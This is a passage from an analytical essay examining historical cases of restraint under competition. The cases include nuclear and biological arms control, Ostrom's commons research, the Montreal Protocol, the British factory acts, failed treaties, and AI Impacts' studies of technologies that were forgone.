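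The bombing ruined much of Iran's nuclear programme, so it may have delayed an Iranian weapon. It also ended most of the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was building one, and gave Iranian leaders a stronger reason to want one. If Iran built a nuclear weapon, other countries could follow one after another, as people feared in the 1960s. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear weapon, his country would do the same as soon as possible.

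The wider treaty is also under strain. In May 2026 its members ended a four-week review without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. A dispute over Iran blocked the final attempt, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. Members' legal obligations remain in force, but the bargain is harder to defend when the nuclear powers show little interest in their part of it.

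### After New START

The NPT limited the number of states with nuclear weapons, and agreements between Washington and Moscow limited the size of their arsenals. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. Much of the decline followed the end of the Cold War, which made large arsenals less useful and easier to negotiate away.

The last of these agreements, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding cap for the first time since 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both sides' deployed arsenals could nearly double if they loaded their missiles and bombers to capacity. It considers such a large increase highly unlikely, but expects that some systems may soon carry more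 warheads.

Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023, but American officials saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. Some restraint therefore survived for three years with little formal verification. Satellites and other intelligence helped, and both countries had planned their new weapons assuming the limits would last. Those plans can change now that the treaty has ended.

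Talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no date and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses to join talks on three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Military stockpiles worldwide grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, a small increase compared with the earlier cuts.

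### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder test of restraint, because the treaty against them has no inspectors. In 1969 the United States had a working biological arsenal that included anthrax and the bacteria that cause tularaemia. The usual competitive argument applied, since the Soviet Union was also working on such weapons and might gain an advantage if America stopped.

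The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was among the scientists who feared that American research would help biological weapons spread. He argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from biological ones, but that its research could show poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale at low cost. His forecast depended on the research continuing, which the American government could control.

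In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to promise the same. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

This decision also helped to produce an agreement, whereas step 4 of the standard argument implies that such a decision only lets rivals take the lead. Britain had already proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, but until 1971 the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and almost every state has joined.

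The Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Inspections would have been difficult, because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Western governments also thought the weapons had so little military value that they could tolerate some risk of cheating. Members later spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

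### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons work. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to engineer bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

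In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Meselson and other scientists later mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments had long suspected a secret biological weapons programme, but they did not learn its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to stop.

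Many who ran the programme apparently believed the Americans had one too. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in a memoir that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or put to other uses. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued that in the years around Nixon's decision American agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme.

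If Soviet leaders sincerely believed this, they may have been in an assurance game like the one in Table B of the race argument. Inspections of American laboratories could then have removed the Soviet Union's reason to cheat, so the lack of verification would have been a serious mistake.

But the belief that the Americans were cheating does not fully explain the programme. Soviet scientists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new kinds of weapon, and that Soviet biology needed money to catch up with the West. Those were reasons to go ahead whatever the Americans did. Alibek also knew what his superiors told him, not necessarily what they believed. A story about American cheating was a convenient way to motivate staff who were breaking a treaty. If the leaders mainly wanted an advantage, the game was closer to a prisoner's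 dilemma. In that case, visits to American sites would not have been enough, and the treaty would have needed a way to catch and penalise Soviet violations.

### Why other countries held back

Outside the Soviet Union, few governments are known to have built biological weapons after 1975. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa's apartheid government ran a smaller programme, partly to make poisons for assassinations. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, and both deny it.

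One explanation is that biological weapons are not very useful. Germs take days to make people ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight make their effects unpredictable, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own population. Nuclear powers also had another way to deter attacks. Because these states had a good alternative, biological weapons would fail Barnett and colleagues' test for technologies that people cannot refuse.

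That explanation is weaker for states without nuclear weapons, which lacked that alternative and still mostly held back. Not everyone agreed that the weapons were useless, either. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs across very large areas. The heads of the US armed forces wanted to keep the option of using the weapons, and Soviet leaders kept funding them for two decades.

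The norm against biological weapons probably made them even less useful. A government that breaks the ban has to hide the weapon, but a weapon cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. Secrecy also makes it harder to train troops, and a single defector can expose the programme. A norm can therefore discourage even a government that has no moral objection to the weapons, as long as it cares about being caught.

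It is uncertain how well the norm worked, because the lack of inspections also makes it hard to count the violators. A survey of known programmes in 1985 would have missed most of the largest one in history. Most likely, the norm and the weapons' limited value reinforced each other, and many governments obeyed the ban because they were giving up little. The norm alone did not restrain a superpower that thought it had something to gain.

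### Containment without abolition

Some countries able to build a nuclear bomb never did, so a forecast in the 1960s that all of them would do so would have been wrong. Kennedy's forecast is harder to judge, because governments acted on the danger he described, though mostly by means other than the test ban he was discussing. Meselson's warning about biological weapons is hard to judge for the same reason. The useful part of each forecast was its condition, which governments could try to change.

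Neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention has restrained every state with the means and motive to build the weapons it covers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme while the convention was in force. Yet many countries that could have built these weapons did not, and some that had them gave them up. An agreement that restrains most states can be well worth having if each additional arsenal adds to the danger. It is much less reassuring if a single violator can cause the whole disaster.

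## Commercial competition that was limited by agreement or law

People have limited commercial competition in three cases where others have argued that it leaves no room for restraint: shared pastures, the ozone layer and British factories. Restraint can seem impossible because a fisherman who leaves fish in the sea may lose them to another boat, and a manufacturer who gives up a cheap chemical or a long working day may lose customers to one who does not. But a parliament or a village assembly can often make rules that bind all the commercial rivals, which is an advantage they have over nuclear powers.

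### The tragedy of the commons

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of the argument in a 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons". He imagined a pasture open to everyone, where a herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herders. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and one more cow earns its owner £100 but does £300 of damage. The owner bears only £30 of the damage, so he adds the cow even though the group loses £200 overall, and the other nine herders reason the same way.

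Hardin wrote that each man is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit". He later explained why his title calls this a tragedy in an encyclopedia article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*: "Inevitability justifies the epithet tragedy".

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out Hardin's argument as a prisoner's dilemma between two herders. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Many writers had concluded from such models that the state must take over shared resources or divide them into private property. Ostrom objected that they had mistaken an assumption of the model, that the players cannot change the rules, for a fact about the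 world. Herders often can change the rules, unlike the jailed prisoners in the original story.

A government can also make matters worse if it knows too little. Suppose it fines overgrazers 2 units, and its officials judge each herder correctly with probability a. If the other herder holds back, a herder who also holds back expects 10 − 2(1 − a), because officials sometimes fine him by mistake, and one who overgrazes expects 11 − 2a. Holding back is the better choice only if a is above 75%, and the threshold is the same if the other herder overgrazes. Officials who are right 70% of the time would therefore collect fines from both herders without stopping the overgrazing. Neighbours may well do better, because they see each other's cows every day.

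### A Swiss village and a Sri Lankan beach

Törbel, which the anthropologist Robert Netting studied in the 1970s, is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Families there own their fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pastures and forests. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to regulate the shared land. Under a rule from 1517, nobody may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the money.

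The rules take little effort to enforce. Someone already has to count each family's cows at the start of the summer to determine its share of the cheese. The village forester marks the trees that are ready, and teams of villagers cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. The households then draw lots for the piles, so nobody gains by making one bigger than the rest. The villagers vote on the rules themselves, and an outsider who buys land in Törbel gains no right to the pastures or forests.

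Ostrom reports that the land in Törbel has stayed productive for centuries. The anthropologist Tobias Haller and colleagues describe other organisations across Switzerland that have managed shared pastures and forests for several hundred years.

Törbel faced less pressure than Hardin's herders because late marriage and emigration kept its population down until the nineteenth century. Netting also thought that shared ownership suits land that yields little per acre and is hard to improve, which is true of Alpine pasture. And Ostrom chose Törbel because its rules had lasted, so the case doesn't show how often such rules last. But one lasting case is enough to refute the claim that sharing a pasture must ruin it.

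Fishermen at Mawelle, on the south coast of Sri Lanka, also had sensible rules, but they failed. The men fished from the beach with large nets that each took at least eight people to haul in. About 20 nets took turns in an order that gave each a fair chance at the best place and time of day. Each net was divided into eight shares, so the owner of one share received about 1/160 of the catch.

Trouble began when the population grew. If a man left his one share to two sons, each would receive 1/320 of the catch. But if one of them joined with others to build a 21st net, each brother would receive 1/168. Once there were enough nets to catch the available fish, the brothers' gain reduced the other families' catch.

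A 1933 law limited the number of nets, but officials did not enforce it. Then a new road and an ice factory made it easier to sell fresh fish, and the price rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other fishermen tried to shut out the new nets by skipping the last of the old nets and restarting the sequence from the first. This worked twice, but at the third attempt, in 1966, the two sides fought at sea, and police stayed in the village for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. The official total reached 108, and a man with a single share could earn a living from it only about one year in three.

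The fishermen at Mawelle knew that their shared resource was being overused, and most of them wanted to stop it. They failed because they had no power to enforce a limit against people with friends in government. The state protected the people who were overusing the resource, whereas Hardin's followers expected the state to save shared resources.

### Testing Ostrom's principles

Ostrom used cases like these to derive eight "design principles" that seemed to distinguish lasting arrangements from failures. None of the failures in the book met more than three of them.

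*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies, which described 77 usable cases. It split three of the principles in two, so there are eleven rows below. The totals differ because few cases had information on every point.

| Principle | Successes with it | Successes without it | Failures with it | Failures without it |
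|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits match their contributions | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
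| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 8. Large systems have several layers of organisation | 27 | 4 | 13 | 7 |

Monitors who answer to the users have the strongest link with success. Of the 28 cases with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 without them. Layers of organisation have the weakest link, with success in 27 of the 40 cases that had them and 4 of the 11 that lacked them. For every principle, at least twice as many cases fitted Ostrom's theory as contradicted it.

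These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards after a forest has deteriorated. Cox and colleagues also relied on the original researchers' judgements of whether each case had succeeded. Several critics think the first principle is too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, use overlapping pastures and negotiate access as they need it, so a fixed boundary might do them more harm than good.

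The small size of Ostrom's cases is a bigger limitation when applying the principles to world markets. Each case lay within a single country, and the largest had about 15,000 users. Ostrom accepted that Hardin's model predicts well where many people use a resource but do not talk to each other and cannot change the rules, and cited the collapse of the Pacific sardine and Antarctic blue whale fisheries as examples.

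Hardin also qualified his argument. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) called leaving out the word "unmanaged" the "weightiest mistake" of the original essay. He wrote that a managed commons may work or fail, but that in an unmanaged one "ruin is inevitable". The encyclopedia article also acknowledges that some English villages had protected their common pastures by giving each herdsman a fixed quota of animals.

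That extra word makes the claim conditional. It was arguably conditional from the start, since Hardin's 1968 essay already recommended a remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". But readers remembered the doomed herders better than the remedy, and some recommended replacing local rules that worked.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

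A country had little reason to give up CFCs alone. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, as the OECD pointed out in 1997, so a country that gave them up would pay the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. Its factories might also lose business to foreign ones, which would then make more CFCs, an effect economists call leakage. American producers used this argument in the early 1980s to oppose any rules that applied only to the United States. They could point out that the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and that world production was growing again a few years later. Much of that growth came from other uses, though, so leakage was not the only cause.

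In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits much of the treaty's success to a rule that banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members.

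A simple example shows how the ban changed the incentives. Suppose a country would save $100 million a year by staying out, but would lose $200 million a year in trade if every other country joined, and that this loss is proportional to the members' share of the world market. If members make up a third of the market, the country loses $67 million in trade and gains $33 million overall by staying out. If they make up two thirds, it loses $133 million in trade and is $33 million worse off. The country breaks even when members make up half the market.

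The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country wants to join if it expects enough others to. The treaty also kept early members from being bound almost alone, because it could not take effect until countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

The threat was believable because carrying it out would serve members' own interests by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, they never had to carry it out because the threat was enough. Poorer members also got extra time, and a fund covered their costs. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. The treaty had 163 members in 1997, and every country in the United Nations has since joined.

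DuPont, the American company that made more CFCs than any other, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but shelved the work because they would have cost more than CFCs and few customers would have bought them voluntarily. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits, but in early March 1988 its chairman told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over much of the world, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

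Scientific evidence clearly mattered to that decision, but so did the companies' financial interests. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so a worldwide ban would give them a new market in place of the one they lost. These financial interests are the main rival explanation for the treaty's success. Barrett accepts that conditions were "unusually favourable", since ozone loss would harm every country and the substitutes were fairly cheap.

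But substitutes alone would probably not have been enough. While CFCs were legal and cheaper, a refrigerator maker that switched would have been at a disadvantage. The treaty created the demand that made substitutes worth developing, much as subsidies did for wind and solar power.

The members have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. In 2022 its scientific panel projected that, under current policies, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Many of the first replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those as well.

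Some producers have cheated. Smugglers ran a thriving black market in CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists could detect the illegal production, even though inspectors had not found the factories, because monitoring stations can measure the gas hundreds of miles downwind. This makes a CFC ban much easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons.

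### The ten-hour day

In the 1830s British cotton mills commonly ran for about twelve hours a day, and reformers wanted Parliament to cut this to ten. The economist Nassau Senior replied in 1837 that a mill earned its entire profit in the last hour. In his example, a mill worked eleven and a half hours a day and sold £115,000 of goods a year. Of this, £100,000 replaced its capital, £5,000 paid for wear and tear, and £10,000 was net profit. One hour of each day's work produced £10,000 of goods over the year, so Senior concluded that cutting the day by an hour would eliminate the profit.

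Senior was right that a shorter day would reduce the mill owner's profit, but wrong that it would eliminate it, because a mill that runs for less time also uses less cotton and coal. If half of the mill's £105,000 of costs varied with output, a shorter day would save about £4,600, which would remain as profit. If people also worked faster and made up half of the lost output, the profit would be about £7,300.

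Experienced people shared his fear. Leonard Horner, the government's factory inspector for Lancashire, wrote to Senior in 1837 that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences", which workers would feel first. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that opponents of the reform were still quoting this letter ten years later. A petition from Manchester predicted lower output, a fall in the value of mills and machinery, lower wages, and higher prices that would help foreign competitors. One supporter of the reform replied, also according to Hansard, that these effects could not all happen in full. If prices rose, for instance, the extra income would cushion wages and mill values.

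Not all mill owners agreed with the petition. John Fielden, who employed between 2,000 and 3,000 people, said that if the bill destroyed manufacturing he would be voting for "the ruin of myself and family". He argued that earlier factory laws had not held the industry back, according to Hansard. Another owner, Robert Gardner of Preston, cut his mill's day from twelve hours to eleven in 1844 and reported a year later that it produced as much as before. If that was typical, owners who thought competition forced them to run a twelfth hour were wrong. It is less clear that a mill could have cut two hours on its own without falling behind its competitors.

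The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the hours of women and of young people under 18 in textile mills. Since most mills could not run without them, it tended to limit men's hours as well. Some owners got round the Act by bringing the protected workers in and out in shifts, which made it almost impossible for inspectors to tell how long anyone had worked. In 1850 Parliament required all protected workers to work within the same set hours, and in exchange allowed owners an extra half-hour a day.

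The predicted ruin did not come. British mills used about 600 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the mid-1840s and more than a billion in 1860. Data on profits are much less reliable, but investors are unlikely to have built hundreds of new cotton mills in the 1850s if the mills were unprofitable.

This boom cannot be credited to the Act, because it owed much to faster machines, railways, growing foreign markets and cheap cotton grown by enslaved people in the American South. Output might have grown even more without the law. Britain also dominated the world cotton trade, so its mill owners had less to fear from foreign rivals than they claimed. A slump in 1847 had already cut working hours at many mills, which made the reform seem less costly when Parliament voted on it. Even if the law slowed the growth of profits, that would not support Senior's prediction that they would disappear.

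The preface to *A History of Factory Legislation* suggests that the industry could adapt because the law changed how mills competed. Once the law had closed off the "downward way" of competing, through worse conditions for workers, owners had to compete by improving how they made things.

### The potters ask for a law

The early factory laws did not cover the Staffordshire potteries, where about 4,500 children aged eight to twelve worked in the early 1860s. According to Hansard, the minister Henry Bruce told Parliament in 1864 that their day generally lasted eleven or twelve hours under the best masters and sometimes thirteen or fourteen under the worst. Many carried freshly moulded clay into drying rooms heated to around 50°C. Among men aged 45 to 55, deaths from lung disease were almost twice as common in Stoke-upon-Trent as in England and Wales.

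Some employers wanted to end young children's labour. In a petition that a government commission published in 1863, 26 firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, wrote that working so young stunted children's growth and left them ignorant. But they said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent it, because only some would consent. A firm that stopped using young children would have had to pay more for the same work while its rivals did not.

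The potters' argument begins like most claims that competition leaves no choice, but they went on to ask for a law that would bind them all. Bruce thought this was perhaps the first time that employers themselves had started a campaign to protect workers from long hours.

Competition between firms was only part of the problem. Adult potters hired many of the children as assistants. Some of these men did little at the start of the week and then worked very long days to catch up, so the children had to work long days too. The manufacturers told the commission that they could not stop this without causing unrest and delaying their orders. A law therefore helped the manufacturers against their own workmen as well as their competitors, and many of the workmen petitioned against it.

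Opponents also said that there would be too few children if each could work only half the day. Bruce answered that potteries in Glasgow and Newcastle had already replaced some of the children with machines. Parliament passed the law in 1864. It extended the factory rules to potteries and several other trades, and in time limited children under 13 to half a day's work, with school for part of the rest.

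Factory inspectors soon reported that potters had brought in better drying stoves, which were cooler to work in and burned less fuel. Karl Marx, who collected the inspectors' reports for *Capital*, noted that earthenware had not become more expensive to make, and that exports in 1865 were worth about £139,000 more than the average of the previous three years. The law may have had little to do with the increase, since the American Civil War ended that spring and reopened a large market, but the law had not priced British potters out of foreign markets.

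## Agreements that failed, and what separates them from those that held

People who believe that competition defeats restraint can cite agreements that failed because of it. Governments foresaw gas warfare, naval races and missiles with several warheads, and negotiated over all three, but still ended up with most of what they had hoped to avoid.

### The gas ban of 1899

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* counts 27 signatories. The governments gave up little, because none of them yet had a useful gas shell. The American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused to sign, partly because, he argued, nobody could judge a weapon that did not exist.

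The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* is less than a page long in the version published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas. It applied only in wars between its members, and stopped binding any of them if a non-member joined the war. It provided for no inspections or penalties.

By the spring of 1915 the armies on the Western Front were stuck in trenches, and both sides had already tried irritant gases. On 22 April, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine over the French lines. They had fired no projectiles, so Germany could argue that it had not violated the exact wording of the declaration. Britain released its own chlorine five months later. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war.

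This failure is good evidence for step 3 of the standard argument, that nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back. Everyone could see the breach, but that did not prevent it, because a German commander could expect several months' advantage before the enemy replied in kind.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

In 1925 governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war but let countries make and store it. Many members reserved the right to use gas against any country that used it first. Italy, a member, then used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used it in China. The British government expected gas attacks on its cities and handed out about 38 million masks before war broke out in 1939.

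Gas attacks were expected in the Second World War, and Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all had large stocks, but none of them used gas on a significant scale on the battlefields of Europe. Moral objections cannot explain Germany's restraint, since the Nazis murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers.

Fear of retaliation explains much more. Ethiopia and China could not reply in kind, but the main powers in Europe could, and Churchill and Roosevelt publicly threatened to. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected the Allies had them too. That mistake probably encouraged restraint, whereas a false belief about a rival helped speed up the American missile build-up of the late 1950s.

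Gas was also awkward to use because it slowed the attacker's own troops, and the German army relied on horses, which were hard to protect. The restraint was conditional. Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded, and in 1944 Churchill asked his staff to consider using it against German cities, but they advised against it.

The law against gas warfare was almost as weak in 1939 as in 1915. The main difference was that both sides now had gas, masks and trained troops, so whoever used gas first could expect retaliation within days.

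### The 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War the United States and Japan continued to build large fleets, and Britain tried to keep up. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships that should be scrapped. President Harding planned to talk "sweetly and patiently" first and threaten a naval race if that failed, as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in *Navies at Bay* (2010), an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

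The treaty they signed in February 1922 limited capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above eight inches (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, British foreign ministry (FCDO), 1924). America and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each have 175,000. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a capital ship for ten years.

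The ratio was very hard to settle. Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of America's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and the American navy largely agreed, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). No ratio could reassure both navies, because any ratio that let Japan expect to win would make America expect to lose. Japan accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on fortifications across much of the Pacific, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight close to Japan.

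For about five years the treaty worked well. Navies scrapped ships as promised, and governments cut their naval budgets. But the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns without limiting the number of cruisers, so navies began competing to build cruisers of that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop the competition. Another in London in 1930 allowed Japan almost 70% of America's strength in cruisers and other smaller ships, but only a little over 60% in the heaviest cruisers.

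The London compromise enraged many Japanese naval officers. Weeks after Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi won approval for it, a gunman shot him, and he later died of his wounds. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 its delegates walked out of a further conference because Britain and America refused Japan equality. The treaty expired at the end of that year, and five years later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

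Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty openly, as its terms permitted. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, but battleships were hard to hide, and cheating did not end the treaty. Rivalry alone cannot explain the collapse either, because Japan and America were already planning for war with each other in 1922. Dingman puts more weight on changed circumstances. In the 1920s politicians believed that cutting spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s building warships looked like a way out of the Depression.

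A believer in inevitability could fairly reply that no arms treaty lasts forever, because circumstances always change eventually. But they would be conceding that a treaty can stop a race for over a decade.

### Missiles with several warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreements. The agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers at 1,710 for America and 2,347 for the Soviet Union, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. America was already deploying MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that in June 1972 a White House official said America had about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700.

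MIRVs made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left. If each carries six, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 334 missiles and keep 666 in reserve.

Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, proposed in 1969 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were. He warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Timing also mattered because satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a country had finished testing, only inspectors could tell how many warheads sat on a missile. The United States finished its main tests in the summer of 1970.

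President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep America's lead in MIRVs. Under pressure from Congress, they offered a ban on testing and deploying them, but required on-site inspections that they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed tests. It began testing in 1973 and deploying in 1974, and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about "a MIRVed world".

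Historians disagree about whether a ban was possible. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the United States and the Soviet Union could have monitored a ban on tests, and that technological determinism does not explain why arsenals grew past 10,000 warheads. But the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and American officials saw MIRVs as a cheap way to respond. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, doubted that anyone could have won over both the Pentagon and Moscow. An interviewee in the broadcaster WGBH's archive said senior Soviet officials thought their government would have accepted a test ban. Kissinger disputed this.

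Nobody made a serious offer, so the case is not evidence that rivals were unable to agree. It does show that a leader who wants to keep a temporary advantage can delay an agreement until compliance is no longer easy to verify. Together with the cruisers, it also supports a narrower inevitability claim, that rivals who limit one weapon will compete in the most similar weapon they have left unlimited.

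### Technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has looked for restraint more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, and then answer a standard set of questions about the most promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated and eleven plausible ones they have not.

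The three investigated cases involve large sums:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments.
- Many countries have restricted nuclear power, some at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.
- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

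Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). Social norms seemed most powerful when enforceable rules backed them. Scientists had a lot of influence early on. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold within two years. Limits on use also slowed development, because companies that built few nuclear reactors did not learn to build them cheaply. Regulators had reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

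Korzekwa mainly doubted whether anyone was really tempted. An earlier vaccine would have been worth trillions to the world, but its maker might have gained little from launching a month sooner. If so, the competitive pressure was much weaker than that value suggests. Countries that refused nuclear power also did so separately, and Italy's ban did not stop France from building reactors.

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, has compiled a longer list. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed for decades or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet internet and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also includes abandoned national nuclear weapons programmes. Maas says the full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more study. He concludes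 that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected.

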